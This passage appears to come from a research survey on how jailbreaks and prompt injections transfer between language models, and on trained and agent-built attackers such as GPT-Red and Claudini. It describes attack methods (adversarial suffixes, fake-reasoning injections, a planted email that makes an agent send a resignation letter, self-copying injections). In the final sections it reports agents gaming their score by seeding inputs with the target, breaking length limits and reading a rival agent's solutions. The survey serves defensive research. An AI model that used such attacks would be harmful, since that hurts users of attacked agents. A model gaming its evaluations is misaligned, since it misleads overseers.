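The paper's introduction summarises these results as up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. That makes GPT-4 look more vulnerable than it was, and the Claude figure applies only to Claude 2. The highest rates come from the last row, where the attacker tried the three suffixes and a fourth made by joining them, and a request counted as a success if any of the four worked. PaLM-2's replies were partly random, and the researchers checked eight for each suffix, so it had eight chances to fail each time.

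Searching for longer didn't always help. In the run with four models, success on the closed models rose during the first half of the 500 steps and then began to fall, even though the loss on the open models was still falling slowly. Zou and colleagues suspect overfitting, in which the search lowers the loss by exploiting details of the open models that the closed models don't share. Because the loss doesn't show this decline in success, an attacker who never queries the closed models can't tell when to stop.

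### Was Vicuna a special case?

Zou and colleagues suggest that the attack worked so well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna is in some sense a distilled copy of it. Vicuna's developers trained it on replies from ChatGPT, and distillation means training one model to imitate another's outputs. Earlier research on image classifiers found that attacks transfer better between a model and its distilled copy than between unrelated models.

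I think the table only weakly supports this explanation. The suffixes from Vicuna worked about as well on GPT-4 as on GPT-3.5, and nearly as well on PaLM-2, though the attack had eight chances on PaLM-2, which raises its success rate there. Adding Guanaco raised the rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%, which Vicuna's link to ChatGPT can't explain.

The researchers suggested that a better test would be to distil copies of Claude and other models and see whether attacks on those models improved. They did try suffixes optimised on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs, and these had the highest average success across a group of black-box models. But we can't tell from an average over several targets whether the suffixes worked especially well on Claude.

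### Attacks that didn't transfer

*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested transfer among 13 open models and found it inconsistent. The paper disputed the view, encouraged by results from 2023, that one suffix might work on almost any model.

A more recent comparison also shows how much the results depend on the baseline. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) sent 100 harmful requests to six models, with up to 15 attempts per request, and counted a request as a success if any attempt worked. The table compares the plain requests with the same requests plus ready-made GCG suffixes.

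| Target | With GCG suffixes | Plain requests |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 100% | 83% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99% | 56% |
| Llama-2 | 42% | 7% |
| Llama-3 | 40% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2% | 5% |

On GPT-3.5, repeating the request 15 times accounts for more than half of the 99%. On Claude Sonnet 4, the suffixes showed no clear improvement over using no suffix, since a difference of three requests could easily be chance. Claude Sonnet 4 was still vulnerable to another attack in the same study, which disguises the request and succeeded on 60% of requests with a budget of 36 queries.

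Transfer has been even harder to achieve with images. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 open models that read both images and text. Most of these models join an existing vision model to an existing language model with a small connector. They used gradients to find an image that would make a model answer many kinds of harmful requests, then showed the same image to other models.

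Researchers optimised pictures to attack 30 models one at a time. Every attack succeeded on the model it was built for, usually within 500 optimisation steps, but none of the pictures worked on any other model, even one with the same vision component or the same language model. They then optimised pictures against groups of eight models at once. Each picture worked on all eight models in its group but on none outside it.

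Schaeffer and colleagues then tested near-copies of a model to find out how similar two models had to be for an attack to work on both. Claude 3 Opus scored the replies for how harmful and useful they were, and a successful attack on the original model scored about 87.5%.

- Some copies started from the same components but trained on additional data. The picture raised their scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%.
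- Later versions of the same model, saved as training continued, became steadily harder to attack. After three passes through the training data instead of one, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% it reached without an attack.
- One copy trained its connector separately before training the rest, and the picture had no effect on it.

A picture optimised against eight such near-copies together transferred almost perfectly to a ninth, unless the ninth was the one with the separately trained connector. Attacking several models at once can help a great deal, but in these experiments it helped only when the models were very similar to the target.

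Pictures transfer worse than text, which could be related to how much better gradients work on pictures. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one, which suggests that a picture has enough adjustable values for a search to succeed on each model separately, without finding a weakness that the models share. A search over a 20-token suffix has much less freedom. This is my reading of the results, though, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that they lack a clear understanding of the difference. They also stress that their failure to find transferable pictures doesn't prove that none exist.

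Attacks on models that listen to speech follow a similar pattern. *GRM* (2026) altered recordings to attack four audio models and found that the attacks usually succeeded less often on a different model. But alterations developed on one of the four, Qwen2.5-Omni, succeeded about 70% of the time on two others. Those alterations also damaged the speech, and one of the two models got 43% of the words wrong.

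### Similar representations

Schaeffer and colleagues had no mathematical definition of "highly similar". In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested a mathematical definition on text models. They propose that an attack exploits a flaw in how a model represents its input internally, so models with similar representations should have similar flaws.

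They measured similarity with 10,000 harmless prompts. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, and the researchers recorded the list for the last token, four-fifths of the way through the layers. For each prompt they found the 100 others whose lists were closest to it. Two models are similar if they agree about which prompts are neighbours:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{neighbour pairs found in both models}}{\text{neighbour pairs found in either model}}.$$

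If two models share 60 of the 100 neighbours of each prompt, the similarity is $60/140$, or 0.43. The models can represent a prompt with different numbers, and even with lists of different lengths. Because the prompts are harmless, the measure also shouldn't depend on how the models refuse.

The researchers then combined 33 known jailbreak methods with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 inputs, and ran each input ten times on 20 open models, for about two million replies. They defined an input's strength on a model as the judge's average score over the ten replies, and its success as the highest of those scores.

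One way to test transfer between two models is to compare a random input that worked on the target with a random one that failed. If the one that worked was usually the stronger of the two on the surrogate, strength on the surrogate is a good guide to success on the target. Angell and colleagues found that it was always a fairly good guide when the models were very similar, but only sometimes a good one when they were less similar. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion weights.

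This is a correlation, and similar models have other things in common, such as their developer and training data. So the researchers also made models more similar and checked whether transfer improved, much as Zou and colleagues had suggested. They trained a student model on a teacher's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions and never sent the teacher a harmful request. They mixed in refusals the student had written to preserve its safety training.

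The researchers did this with three pairs of models from different families. In the pair that changed most, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the models shared about 59 of every 100 neighbours instead of 44. In all three pairs, known jailbreaks that were strong on the student became more likely to work on the teacher, as did new suffixes found by running GCG on the student.

The experiment is good evidence that distillation improves transfer, but weaker evidence that similar representations are the reason, because distillation also changes how the student writes its replies. Similarity rose sharply early in training and then levelled off, but the gains in transfer didn't follow the same curve. Angell and colleagues attribute this mismatch to measuring similarity at only one layer, which is plausible but leaves the mechanism uncertain.

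This result matters to companies with closed models because a user who collects ordinary answers from such a model may be able to train a better surrogate without sending it anything suspicious. But the targets in this experiment were open models with at most 27 billion weights, so it isn't clear how much the method would help against a much larger model.

Transfer also depends on the request. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, identified three statistical properties that correlate strongly with successful transfer, one of which is a property of the prompt without the suffix. A suffix may therefore seem to transfer well partly because the test included easy requests.

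### Transfer between frontier models

The largest recent body of evidence comes from human attackers in a public prompt-injection competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, which Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, ran with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded.

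In each of the 41 scenarios, the attacker controlled one piece of text that an AI agent would read during a task. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker writes part of a marketing email and tries to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read. To succeed, the attack usually also had to stay hidden, so the assistant's summary couldn't mention the injection or the action it caused. The attackers could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to cause. Real attackers would rarely know as much, so the researchers treat the success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

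Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. To measure transfer, the researchers took 2,679 successful attacks and ran them again on all 13 models and two others. The results depended heavily on where an attack came from:

- The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model.
- The attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded between 25% and 64% of the time on other weak models, 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and never on Claude Opus 4.5.

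Many attacks also failed when the researchers repeated them on the model they had originally broken. Attacks found on the Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model in at least half of cases. An attack that transfers 50% of the time may therefore work about as well on the new model as on the original.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks found on robust models transfer better because they exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. But the same asymmetry would appear if the ranking of attacks by strength were mostly the same for every model, and models differed only in how strong an attack must be to succeed. Suppose that the 500 strongest of 1,000 attacks break a weak model and only the ten strongest break a robust one. All ten would then work on the weak model, but only 2% of the 500 would work on the robust one. Both explanations require the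 models to share some weaknesses. The similarity measure of Angell and colleagues can't explain the asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions, but their measure of strength might.

Participants could find an attack on one model and adapt it for others, which probably raised these figures too. Some of the attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 may have begun as attacks on weaker models.

Attacks found on weaker models occasionally worked on the most robust one, Claude Opus 4.5. About 67 of the 2,679 attacks succeeded on it, and 44 of the 2,679 had first been found on it. If at least half of those 44 worked again, at most about 45 of the successes came from attacks found on other models, or 1.7% of those attacks. Any one string is therefore unlikely to transfer, but an attacker with a large stock of strings can try them all. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL that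 had worked on none of the closed models, and did not release the rest publicly.

These were the leading models of late 2025, and most ran without reasoning. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the company Reflection, lists five more rounds of the competition between early 2026 and August. Gray Swan relaunched its contest in October with $300,000 in prizes, as Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

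### Surrogates with different vocabularies

Automated searches usually start from open models that are much weaker than the target, and in the competition's results, attacks transferred less well from weaker models to stronger ones. Searching on a more varied set of surrogates can make transfer more likely, but GCG makes this difficult because its gradient has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. If one model treats "heronry" as a single token and another splits it into "heron" and "ry", their gradients have different entries and can't be added together. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaking, lists differences in tokenizers, which split text into tokens, among the conditions under which transfer tends to get worse.

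A search without gradients avoids the problem. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) uses a form of random search, which compares only losses. A loss is a single number whatever the vocabulary, so the search can add up losses from models that split text in completely different ways. The paper reports that using this wider range of models significantly improves transfer to closed models. The search needs token probabilities from the surrogates, which anyone running an open model has.

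Li and colleagues also searched without gradients, but they used the surrogate's internal activity. They trained a small classifier to predict from that activity whether a prompt injection would succeed, and used it to choose between small changes to the wording. The finished injections succeeded 49.6% of the time on average across five models, without any queries to those models during the search. The five were GPT-4o mini and four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Two of the open models also served as surrogates, so the average doesn't measure transfer alone.

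Practitioners also describe transfer to stronger models. In a September 2026 interview, Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, discussed jailbreaks found on small open models that "transferred straight to frontier systems," according to the summary of CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*. His account is useful because he sees many attacks, but we can't tell from it how many others failed to transfer.

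### Reusing a strategy or an algorithm

Dziemian and colleagues also used language models to sort the competition's attempts into 27 strategies, such as promising rewards or faking the model's own reasoning. Fake reasoning was the most successful, working in 4.3% of attempts, compared with about 3.2% for all attempts. It ranked among the top three strategies for OpenAI's models, for Claude and for the open models, so it seems to work across models. But the choice of strategy improved the odds only slightly, so most of an attack's success must have come from how the attacker carried it out.

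Templates were more useful than general strategies. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the task as a simulation with its own control panel. Together they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Such an attack needs only a few new words for each target, so reusing it takes almost as little work as reusing an exact input.

A fixed input can also become less useful as developers train against it. Luo and Han tested three well-known prompts that tell a chatbot to play a character without rules. Each prompt worked for at least 95% of requests on Vicuna, but for at most 1% on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Without the prompts, 7% of requests succeeded on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude Sonnet 4. Luo and Han think newer safety training has taught models to recognise these characters, in which case adding the prompt makes a refusal more likely.

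A search algorithm can adapt to such changes because it produces new inputs for each target. GCG found different suffixes for Vicuna and Llama-2, and the algorithms that AI agents devised in *Claudini* also worked on models not used to develop them. Running the search again is therefore a better way to test a new model than replaying old attacks. If the tester can't search on the new model directly, the best attacks to replay are probably those that broke the most robust models available.

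## Can AI systems learn to attack, or devise better attack methods?

Rerunning a search on each new model discards most of what earlier searches found. GCG starts every run from an arbitrary suffix, and PAIR never updates its attacker model's weights. Researchers have tried two ways to retain more from earlier searches. One is to train an attacker model, so that each success or failure changes the weights used to generate the next attack. The other is to use an AI agent to improve the search method, so that later searches start with a better algorithm.

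### Paying for the search once

Suppose a fresh search costs $c_s$ queries per attack, while a trained attacker costs $F$ queries to train and then $c_t$ queries per attack. Training becomes cheaper once the number of attacks exceeds

$$N = \frac{F}{c_s - c_t}.$$

Suppose, as a hypothetical, that training an attacker takes a million queries and the trained attacker then needs five per attack. After about 10,500 attacks, it will have used fewer queries in total, including training, than a search that needs 100 per attack. GCG needs 256,000 per attack, so the trained attacker will have used fewer than GCG after only four. A company that wants a steady supply of attacks for training its own models will pass either number quickly, but someone who wants to check one chatbot on 50 requests may never reach 10,500.

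The saving also shrinks if the developer changes the target so that the old attacks fail, because the attacker then needs more training, which adds to $F$.

### One training step

Perez and colleagues already trained an attacker with reinforcement learning in 2022. Leaving out their penalty for drifting from the starting model, the objective is

$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{g \sim D,\; x \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid g)}\big[R(g, x, M(x))\big].$$

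Here $\theta$ is the attacker's weights, $g$ is a goal drawn from a collection $D$, $\pi_\theta(x \mid g)$ is the probability that the attacker writes input $x$ when given that goal, and $R$ is the judge's reward for the target's reply $M(x)$. The search is now over weights that produce inputs, rather than over the inputs themselves as in the original search problem.

The gradient comes from the identity that Geisler and colleagues used in their REINFORCE attack, but on the other side of the conversation. They needed the gradient of the target's log probabilities, and so the target's weights. A trained attacker needs only the gradient of its own log probabilities:

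$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[R \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x \mid g)\big].$$

The target can therefore be a complete black box.

Suppose the attacker writes four questions for the heron chatbot, and only the third, about the name for a treetop colony, draws out the forbidden letters. The rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 0. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each reward with the others in its group:

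$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so the three failures each get an advantage of about −0.58 and the success gets 1.73. The update makes every token of the third question more likely, in proportion to 1.73, and every token of the other three less likely, in proportion to 0.58. If the third question opened with "Good morning", that greeting would get the same credit as the word "colony". Over many groups, the greeting should turn up in failures about as often as in successes, so its credit should roughly cancel.

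A single success among $n$ attempts gets an advantage of $\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 7.9 for 64 attempts, so rare discoveries have a large effect. But if every attempt in a group fails, the rewards are equal and the attacker learns nothing from them. When one attempt in a thousand succeeds, this happens in 99.6% of groups of four. Yes-or-no rewards, like counting successes by hand, give the least guidance at the start. Larger groups, graded rewards and weaker targets early in training all help.

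Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, trained a small attacker that replaces a few words of a text. Training changes about 0.6 million of its 109.5 million weights. The reward is a weighted average of the drop in a classifier's confidence in the right answer and the similarity in meaning between the old and new texts. For attacks on chatbots, they trained the attacker against the classifier Llama Guard, which takes less compute to run, and queried the chatbots only after training. The trained attacker beat an untrained copy in all six settings and beat PAIR in four, and it used fewer queries to the target than PAIR in all six. So part of $F$ can go to a surrogate that needs less compute and that the target's owner never sees.

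### The attacker for the Atlas browser

Trained attackers were applied to prompt injection later than to jailbreaks, partly because it is hard to write a judge for injections. A jailbreak judge can check every reply for harm, but an injection may aim at anything the user didn't want, even a reply in the wrong language. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) dealt with this by generating a separate reward for each goal. The paper describes its method as probably the first automated red-teaming method for indirect prompt injection.

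A year later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described a trained attacker for a product already in use. Atlas is a web browser with an agent mode, in which a model reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to write injections for this agent. Each attack contains a small search of its own:

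1. While reasoning, the attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator.
2. The simulator runs the browser agent on material that contains the draft.
3. It returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacker revises the draft and tries again, several times, before it commits to a final version.

The weights stay fixed during these four steps. They change afterwards, when the training process rewards the attacks that worked.

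The record in the third step contains much more information than an outside attacker gets, because OpenAI doesn't show users its models' full reasoning. Suppose the heron chatbot refuses a question about a grey bird, and its reasoning reads, "The user is asking for the bird's name, which I must not give." An attacker who saw this would know that the chatbot was checking for requests for the name, and might move on to colonies at once. OpenAI counts on this advantage to find attacks before outsiders do.

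OpenAI trained its attacker with reinforcement learning because the harmful tasks are long and success is clear only at the end. According to the company, most earlier automated red teaming produced simple failures, such as outputting a particular string or taking one unwanted action, whereas this attacker could steer the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. In OpenAI's example, the attacker plants an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, follows its instructions, and sends the chief executive a resignation letter instead.

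The attacker also found strategies that had not come up in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI trained a new version of the browser agent against its attacks and released it to all Atlas users. The announcement is evidence that a trained attacker can find new and elaborate failures, but readers can't judge how common they were because it contains no success rates from before or after the new training. OpenAI expected the work to continue and wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

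### GPT-Red

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) describes a more ambitious attempt to train an attacker. The company trained GPT-Red with about as much computation as some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a finished product.

In the basic set-up, the attacker trains against a target that never changes. GPT-Red instead trained by self-play against a varied group of defender models that were training at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward when it caused a valid failure, and a defender earned one when it resisted the attack and still finished the user's task. Without the requirement to finish the task, a defender could earn rewards by ignoring every web page and email it was asked to read. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped earning rewards and GPT-Red had to find new ones.

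Each training scenario specified what counted as a success and which text GPT-Red could write, such as part of a file, a web page banner, the body of an email or the output of a tool. By the end of training, GPT-Red could successfully attack nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5.

OpenAI then tested it in three situations outside its training:

- **Against human red teamers.** OpenAI rebuilt the prompt-injection arena of Dziemian and colleagues and had both people and GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the people in 13%.
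- **On a vending machine.** An AI agent from the company Andon Labs ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulated copy, where it could watch the agent's actions. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order.
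- **Against an untrained rival.** On ten scenarios in which a coding agent could leak private data, GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 with instructions to attack, and it used fewer tokens.

The 84% is the share of scenarios with at least one success. It would rise with more attempts, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts for each side. A program can try far more often than a person, so some of the gap may come from the number of attempts. Making more attempts still helps a company find failures, but the gap doesn't mean that each of GPT-Red's attacks was six times as good as a human one.

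The coding test is better evidence that the training itself helped, because the rival was also a capable language model. The vending machine result shows that an attack can carry over from a simulation to a working system, but it comes from only one system, which the simulation closely matched.

OpenAI has kept GPT-Red internal. The company says it is too dangerous to release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*. That is a sensible precaution, but outside researchers therefore can't repeat the comparison with people or try GPT-Red on other companies' models.

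### Robustness to the attacker that trained you

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to make its own models harder to attack. For six months it trained a series of increasingly strong attackers and used them in training each production model since GPT-5.3. The finished GPT-Red wrote injections for training GPT-5.6 Sol, which then failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's attempts at direct prompt injection in environments held out of training. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections, it failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI also checked that the model hadn't become safer just by refusing more or doing less, and found no loss of ordinary abilities.

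Because the environments were new to GPT-5.6, the 0.05% shows that it learned something more general than a list of scenarios. But the attacker was still GPT-Red, which GPT-5.6 had trained against. GPT-Red had finished its own training before GPT-5.6 learned from its attacks, so it had not trained against the resulting defenses.

If the heron chatbot were trained on ten thousand questions from an attacker that had learned to ask about nests and colonies, it would learn to avoid "heronry", and the attacker's success rate would fall close to zero. But a question about the area of a triangle would be as effective an attack as before, so the low success rate would partly reflect how narrow the attacker's questions were.

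An average can also hide weak spots. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of direct injections that OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought", which succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. The rate on GPT-5.6 Sol is below 10%, which is a large improvement, but even a 5% rate would be a hundred times the overall average. People can find this weakness too, since the human competitors in Dziemian and colleagues' arena had their best results with what seems to be a similar idea, faking the model's own reasoning.

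Even a 0.05% success rate means about one success in 2,000 attempts. If attempts were independent and each had that chance, an attacker would need about 1,400 of them for a 50% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and many scenarios may be impossible to break while a few are fairly easy.

OpenAI could test how much of the robustness is general by training GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6 Sol and measuring how far the success rate recovers. Testing with attackers of a different origin would also help. Nasr and colleagues, for example, also had people attack the defences they studied, and those attacks succeeded. OpenAI says that it will keep using human and outside red teamers alongside GPT-Red, and that further self-play has continued to reveal new threats.

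In September, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found prompt injections that copy themselves (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). In simulations, agents that read such an injection wrote it into their own emails and files, much as a computer worm spreads from one machine to the next. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations and plans to train future models against the behaviour. An agent that rarely fails when tested on one set of attack goals, such as leaking data, may still be vulnerable to attacks with a goal that nobody thought to test.

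### Self-play in published research

Academic work on self-play uses much smaller models but reports what happens when other attackers replace the original one. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a single model plays both attacker and defender. It receives a plain request, rewrites it as an attack, and then answers that attack. It can reason privately before writing in each role. Because the same weights receive opposite rewards, the researchers normalise the advantages separately for each role, which they found essential.

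Half of the plain requests are harmless. The attacker has to rewrite these so they look suspicious but stay harmless, and it wins if the defender refuses. With the heron chatbot, the attacker might ask about a crane on a building site in words that suggest a bird. Without such cases, the defender could win every round by refusing everything.

The idealised game is

$$\min_{\pi_A} \max_{\pi_D} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big],$$

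where $\pi_A$ and $\pi_D$ are the attacker's and defender's ways of playing, $x$ is the attack and $y$ the reply. The reward $r$ lies between −1 and 1, and is negative for an unsafe reply, zero for a refusal and positive for a reply that is safe and useful. Liu and colleagues prove that if the two players reach a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither can do better by changing only its own play, the defender's reply to any possible prompt is safe.

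The defender can always get zero by refusing everything, so its average reward at equilibrium is at least zero. If some prompt still drew a negative reward, the attacker could do better by sending that prompt every time. The attacker can't do better at equilibrium, so no such prompt exists.

The guarantee assumes an attacker that could find and send any prompt, and "safe" means only that the reward model scores the response as safe. It also requires an exact equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues say is hard to reach in practice. Training an 8-billion-weight model took about three and a half hours, and no attacker can explore more than a tiny part of the space of prompts in that time. Because the theorem covers only perfect self-play, the experiments have to show how close a real run gets to that result.

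When the researchers trained an attacker against a fixed defender, as Perez and colleagues had, 86.3% of its attacks came to rely on one tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. Exploiting a fixed weakness keeps earning the same reward, so the attacker has no incentive to try other tactics. Self-play removes that reward as the defender learns, which encourages variety even without a separate bonus for it.

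The defender also improved. Before training, Qwen2.5 14B answered 74.2% of a set of disguised harmful requests. Training on a fixed collection of attacks lowered this to 50.5%, while self-play lowered it to 37.2%.

Liu and colleagues then attacked the trained models with three methods not used in the game. The table gives success rates before and after self-play.

| Attack | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
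|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 29.7% → 14.8% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 21.8% → 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 51.8% → 45.2% | 55.5% → 33.6% | 17.0% → 10.5% |
| X-Teaming | 88% → 62% | 88% → 80% | 76% → 66% |

The robustness carried over only partly to other attackers, and best to PAIR, which rewrites a single prompt much as the training attacker did. X-Teaming, in which several agents plan a whole conversation, still succeeded most of the time. In the training game, the attacker sent one message and the defender gave one reply, so the defender had no practice with conversations. A different judge scored X-Teaming, so close comparisons between rows are unreliable, but this doesn't affect the changes within each row. The results show that robustness can weaken when the kind of attack changes, but they can't be used to predict how OpenAI's model would fare, because these models are far smaller than GPT-5.6 Sol and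 their training was far shorter.

In self-play, both players can also benefit from the judge's mistakes. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the judge too, using GRPO to update an attacker, a defender and an evaluator in turn. The evaluator learns to classify replies as unsafe, plain refusals, or safe and helpful, using labels that a group of other models voted on. The defender earns −1, 0 or 1 for these replies, respectively.

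After 16 rounds, the 14-billion-weight attacker succeeded on 67.75% of attempts against Qwen3 8B, up from 21.84%. Its success rate rose from 60% to 90% against a Llama model from Nvidia, and from 13% to 32% against a distilled DeepSeek model. The large differences between the three targets suggest that even a trained attacker's success depends partly on the model it attacks. On JailbreakBench, ten rounds of training cut the success rate of attacks on the 14-billion-weight defender from 31.5% to 4.6%.

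### Agents that write attack algorithms

In *Claudini*, AI agents wrote attack algorithms, whereas a trained attacker writes prompts. The algorithms were of the same type as GCG and searched for suffixes using the target's weights. The main agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, working through the coding tool Claude Code. It started with the code and results of 33 published attacks and a script that scored any new method using a fixed amount of computation. Without human help, it then repeatedly read the earlier results, wrote a new algorithm, ran it and checked the score.

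This is the same cycle of proposing, scoring, selecting and updating, except that each candidate is now a whole search algorithm. To score a candidate, the program has to run it from start to finish on several targets.

The task was to find 15 tokens that make a model output ten randomly chosen tokens. Across 100 experiments, the agent worked on three open models, moving to the next when progress stalled. For comparison, the researchers tuned the settings of 25 of the published methods with Optuna, a standard tuning program, running 100 trials for each method.

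| Method, tested on Qwen2.5 7B | Loss in development | Loss on new targets |
|---|---|---|
| Best published method, original settings | 3.78 | 4.02 |
| The same method, tuned by Optuna | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| Best method by Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

The paper's formula adds up the loss over the ten tokens, but the reported figures look like averages per token, because the methods that failed outright scored about 12. That is roughly the loss from guessing at random among 150,000 tokens. If so, a loss of 0.12 means the model gave each target token a typical probability of 89%, compared with 18% for a loss of 1.70.

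Random tokens are an artificial goal, so the researchers also tried the new algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model that Meta trained specifically to resist prompt injection. The injection had to make the model output the word "Hacked" instead of following the user's instruction. The best new algorithms succeeded on all 50 test instructions, and the best tuned existing method succeeded on 41. The agents had never worked on this model, any related model, or prompt injection. Their algorithms carried over, but still needed Meta-SecAlign's own weights to search for an attack. In a separate run, agents also improved on published attacks against an open safety classifier.

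### Where the improvement came from

The agent's best algorithm mostly combines known parts. It builds on the adaptive dense-to-sparse method of Hu and colleagues, which blends tokens. Claude first added a published trick that scales the gradient as it passes through certain layers, and after some tuning the loss reached 0.54. Claude then changed how the method adds up the losses of its parallel searches, so that running more of them no longer altered the size of each step. Dozens of further versions adjusted only the settings, and one reached a loss of 0.12.

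Many other combinations failed. Combining the same gradient trick with projected gradient descent gave a loss of 8.7, and several changes to the dense-to-sparse method left the loss above 10. The agent didn't need to know in advance which combination would work, because it could compare their scores.

To see how much the library of published attacks mattered, the researchers gave the agents only GCG and access to the internet. Claude's best loss rose from 0.12 to 2.12, worse than Optuna achieved by tuning a published method. GPT-5.5's rose from 1.06 to 6.03, as it did little more than adjust GCG's settings. Claude found one relevant paper online and downloaded a small model to use the paper's method.

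The new ideas were mainly ways to help a search that had stopped improving, such as replacing some tokens at random, and the best algorithm did not use them. The researchers suspect that their set-up held the agents back, since an agent could test an idea only by running a complete attack, while a person would test half-finished versions. Another agent, Kimi K2.6, independently arrived at the same main idea as Claude and did about as well, so the combination may be the most obvious good one to anybody who has read the 33 papers.

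The result is still just as useful for testing defences. A human attacker could have combined these methods too, but evidently nobody had, so defences looked stronger than they were. The paper proposes that any new defence should, at a minimum, withstand attacks developed by agents.

### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to improve the score without improving the attack. GPT-5.5 worked out within eight attempts that the input was longer than the ten-token target output, so it started the search from an input that already contained the target. Models often repeat text from their input, and this lowered the loss to 0.09, below Claude's best. The researchers told the agent to stop and left the trick out of the main comparison.

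This shortcut works for any random string, so testing on new targets, where the loss was 0.04, didn't expose it. It showed up as a poor attack only on Meta-SecAlign, where it did worse than the tuned published methods. A held-out test catches a method that has memorised its training examples, but not one that exploits a flaw in the task itself.

Claude's behaviour in the run on the safety classifier was easier to catch. After about 95 versions, it ran out of real improvements and began to lengthen the suffix beyond the limit, try one random seed after another, and start each run from the best suffix of the previous one. The training loss fell sharply, but the results on new requests did not improve. In another run, GPT-5.5 found that a Claude agent was using the same computers, read the Claude agent's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from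 an earlier point.

### Searching over attack programs with queries alone

*Claudini* needs the target's weights, but AutoRISE, by Gautam and colleagues, applies the same kind of loop to targets that return only text. Claude Opus 4.6 edits a single Python file that sets what kinds of attack to write, how to combine them and which target gets which. A fixed program runs the file for five minutes, and three judge models from different companies vote on each reply. Success counts for 60% of the score, and variety and breadth make up the rest. The program keeps the edit if the score improves and otherwise restores the previous version.

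Besides the score, the agent gets success rates for each technique and target, sample replies, and the judges' reasons, and it keeps notes from one round to the next. It uses these to guess why an edit helped or failed before making the next one.

Gautam and colleagues tested whether the agent's ability to rewrite the program matters. They gave the agent three levels of freedom, with 30 rounds at each level against GPT-4.1. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

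| What the agent could change | Average over the last 13 rounds | Best round |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical settings only | 46% | 55% |
| Settings, plus new attack templates | 64% | 83% |
| Anything in the program | 79% | 85% |

The more the agent could change, the better it did on average. But the best rounds of the second and third versions were nearly equal, so full freedom mostly made good results more consistent. New templates tended to help for only a round or two before their attacks became repetitive. The experiment used only one target, and the researchers note that the advantage might be larger or smaller against a more robust one.

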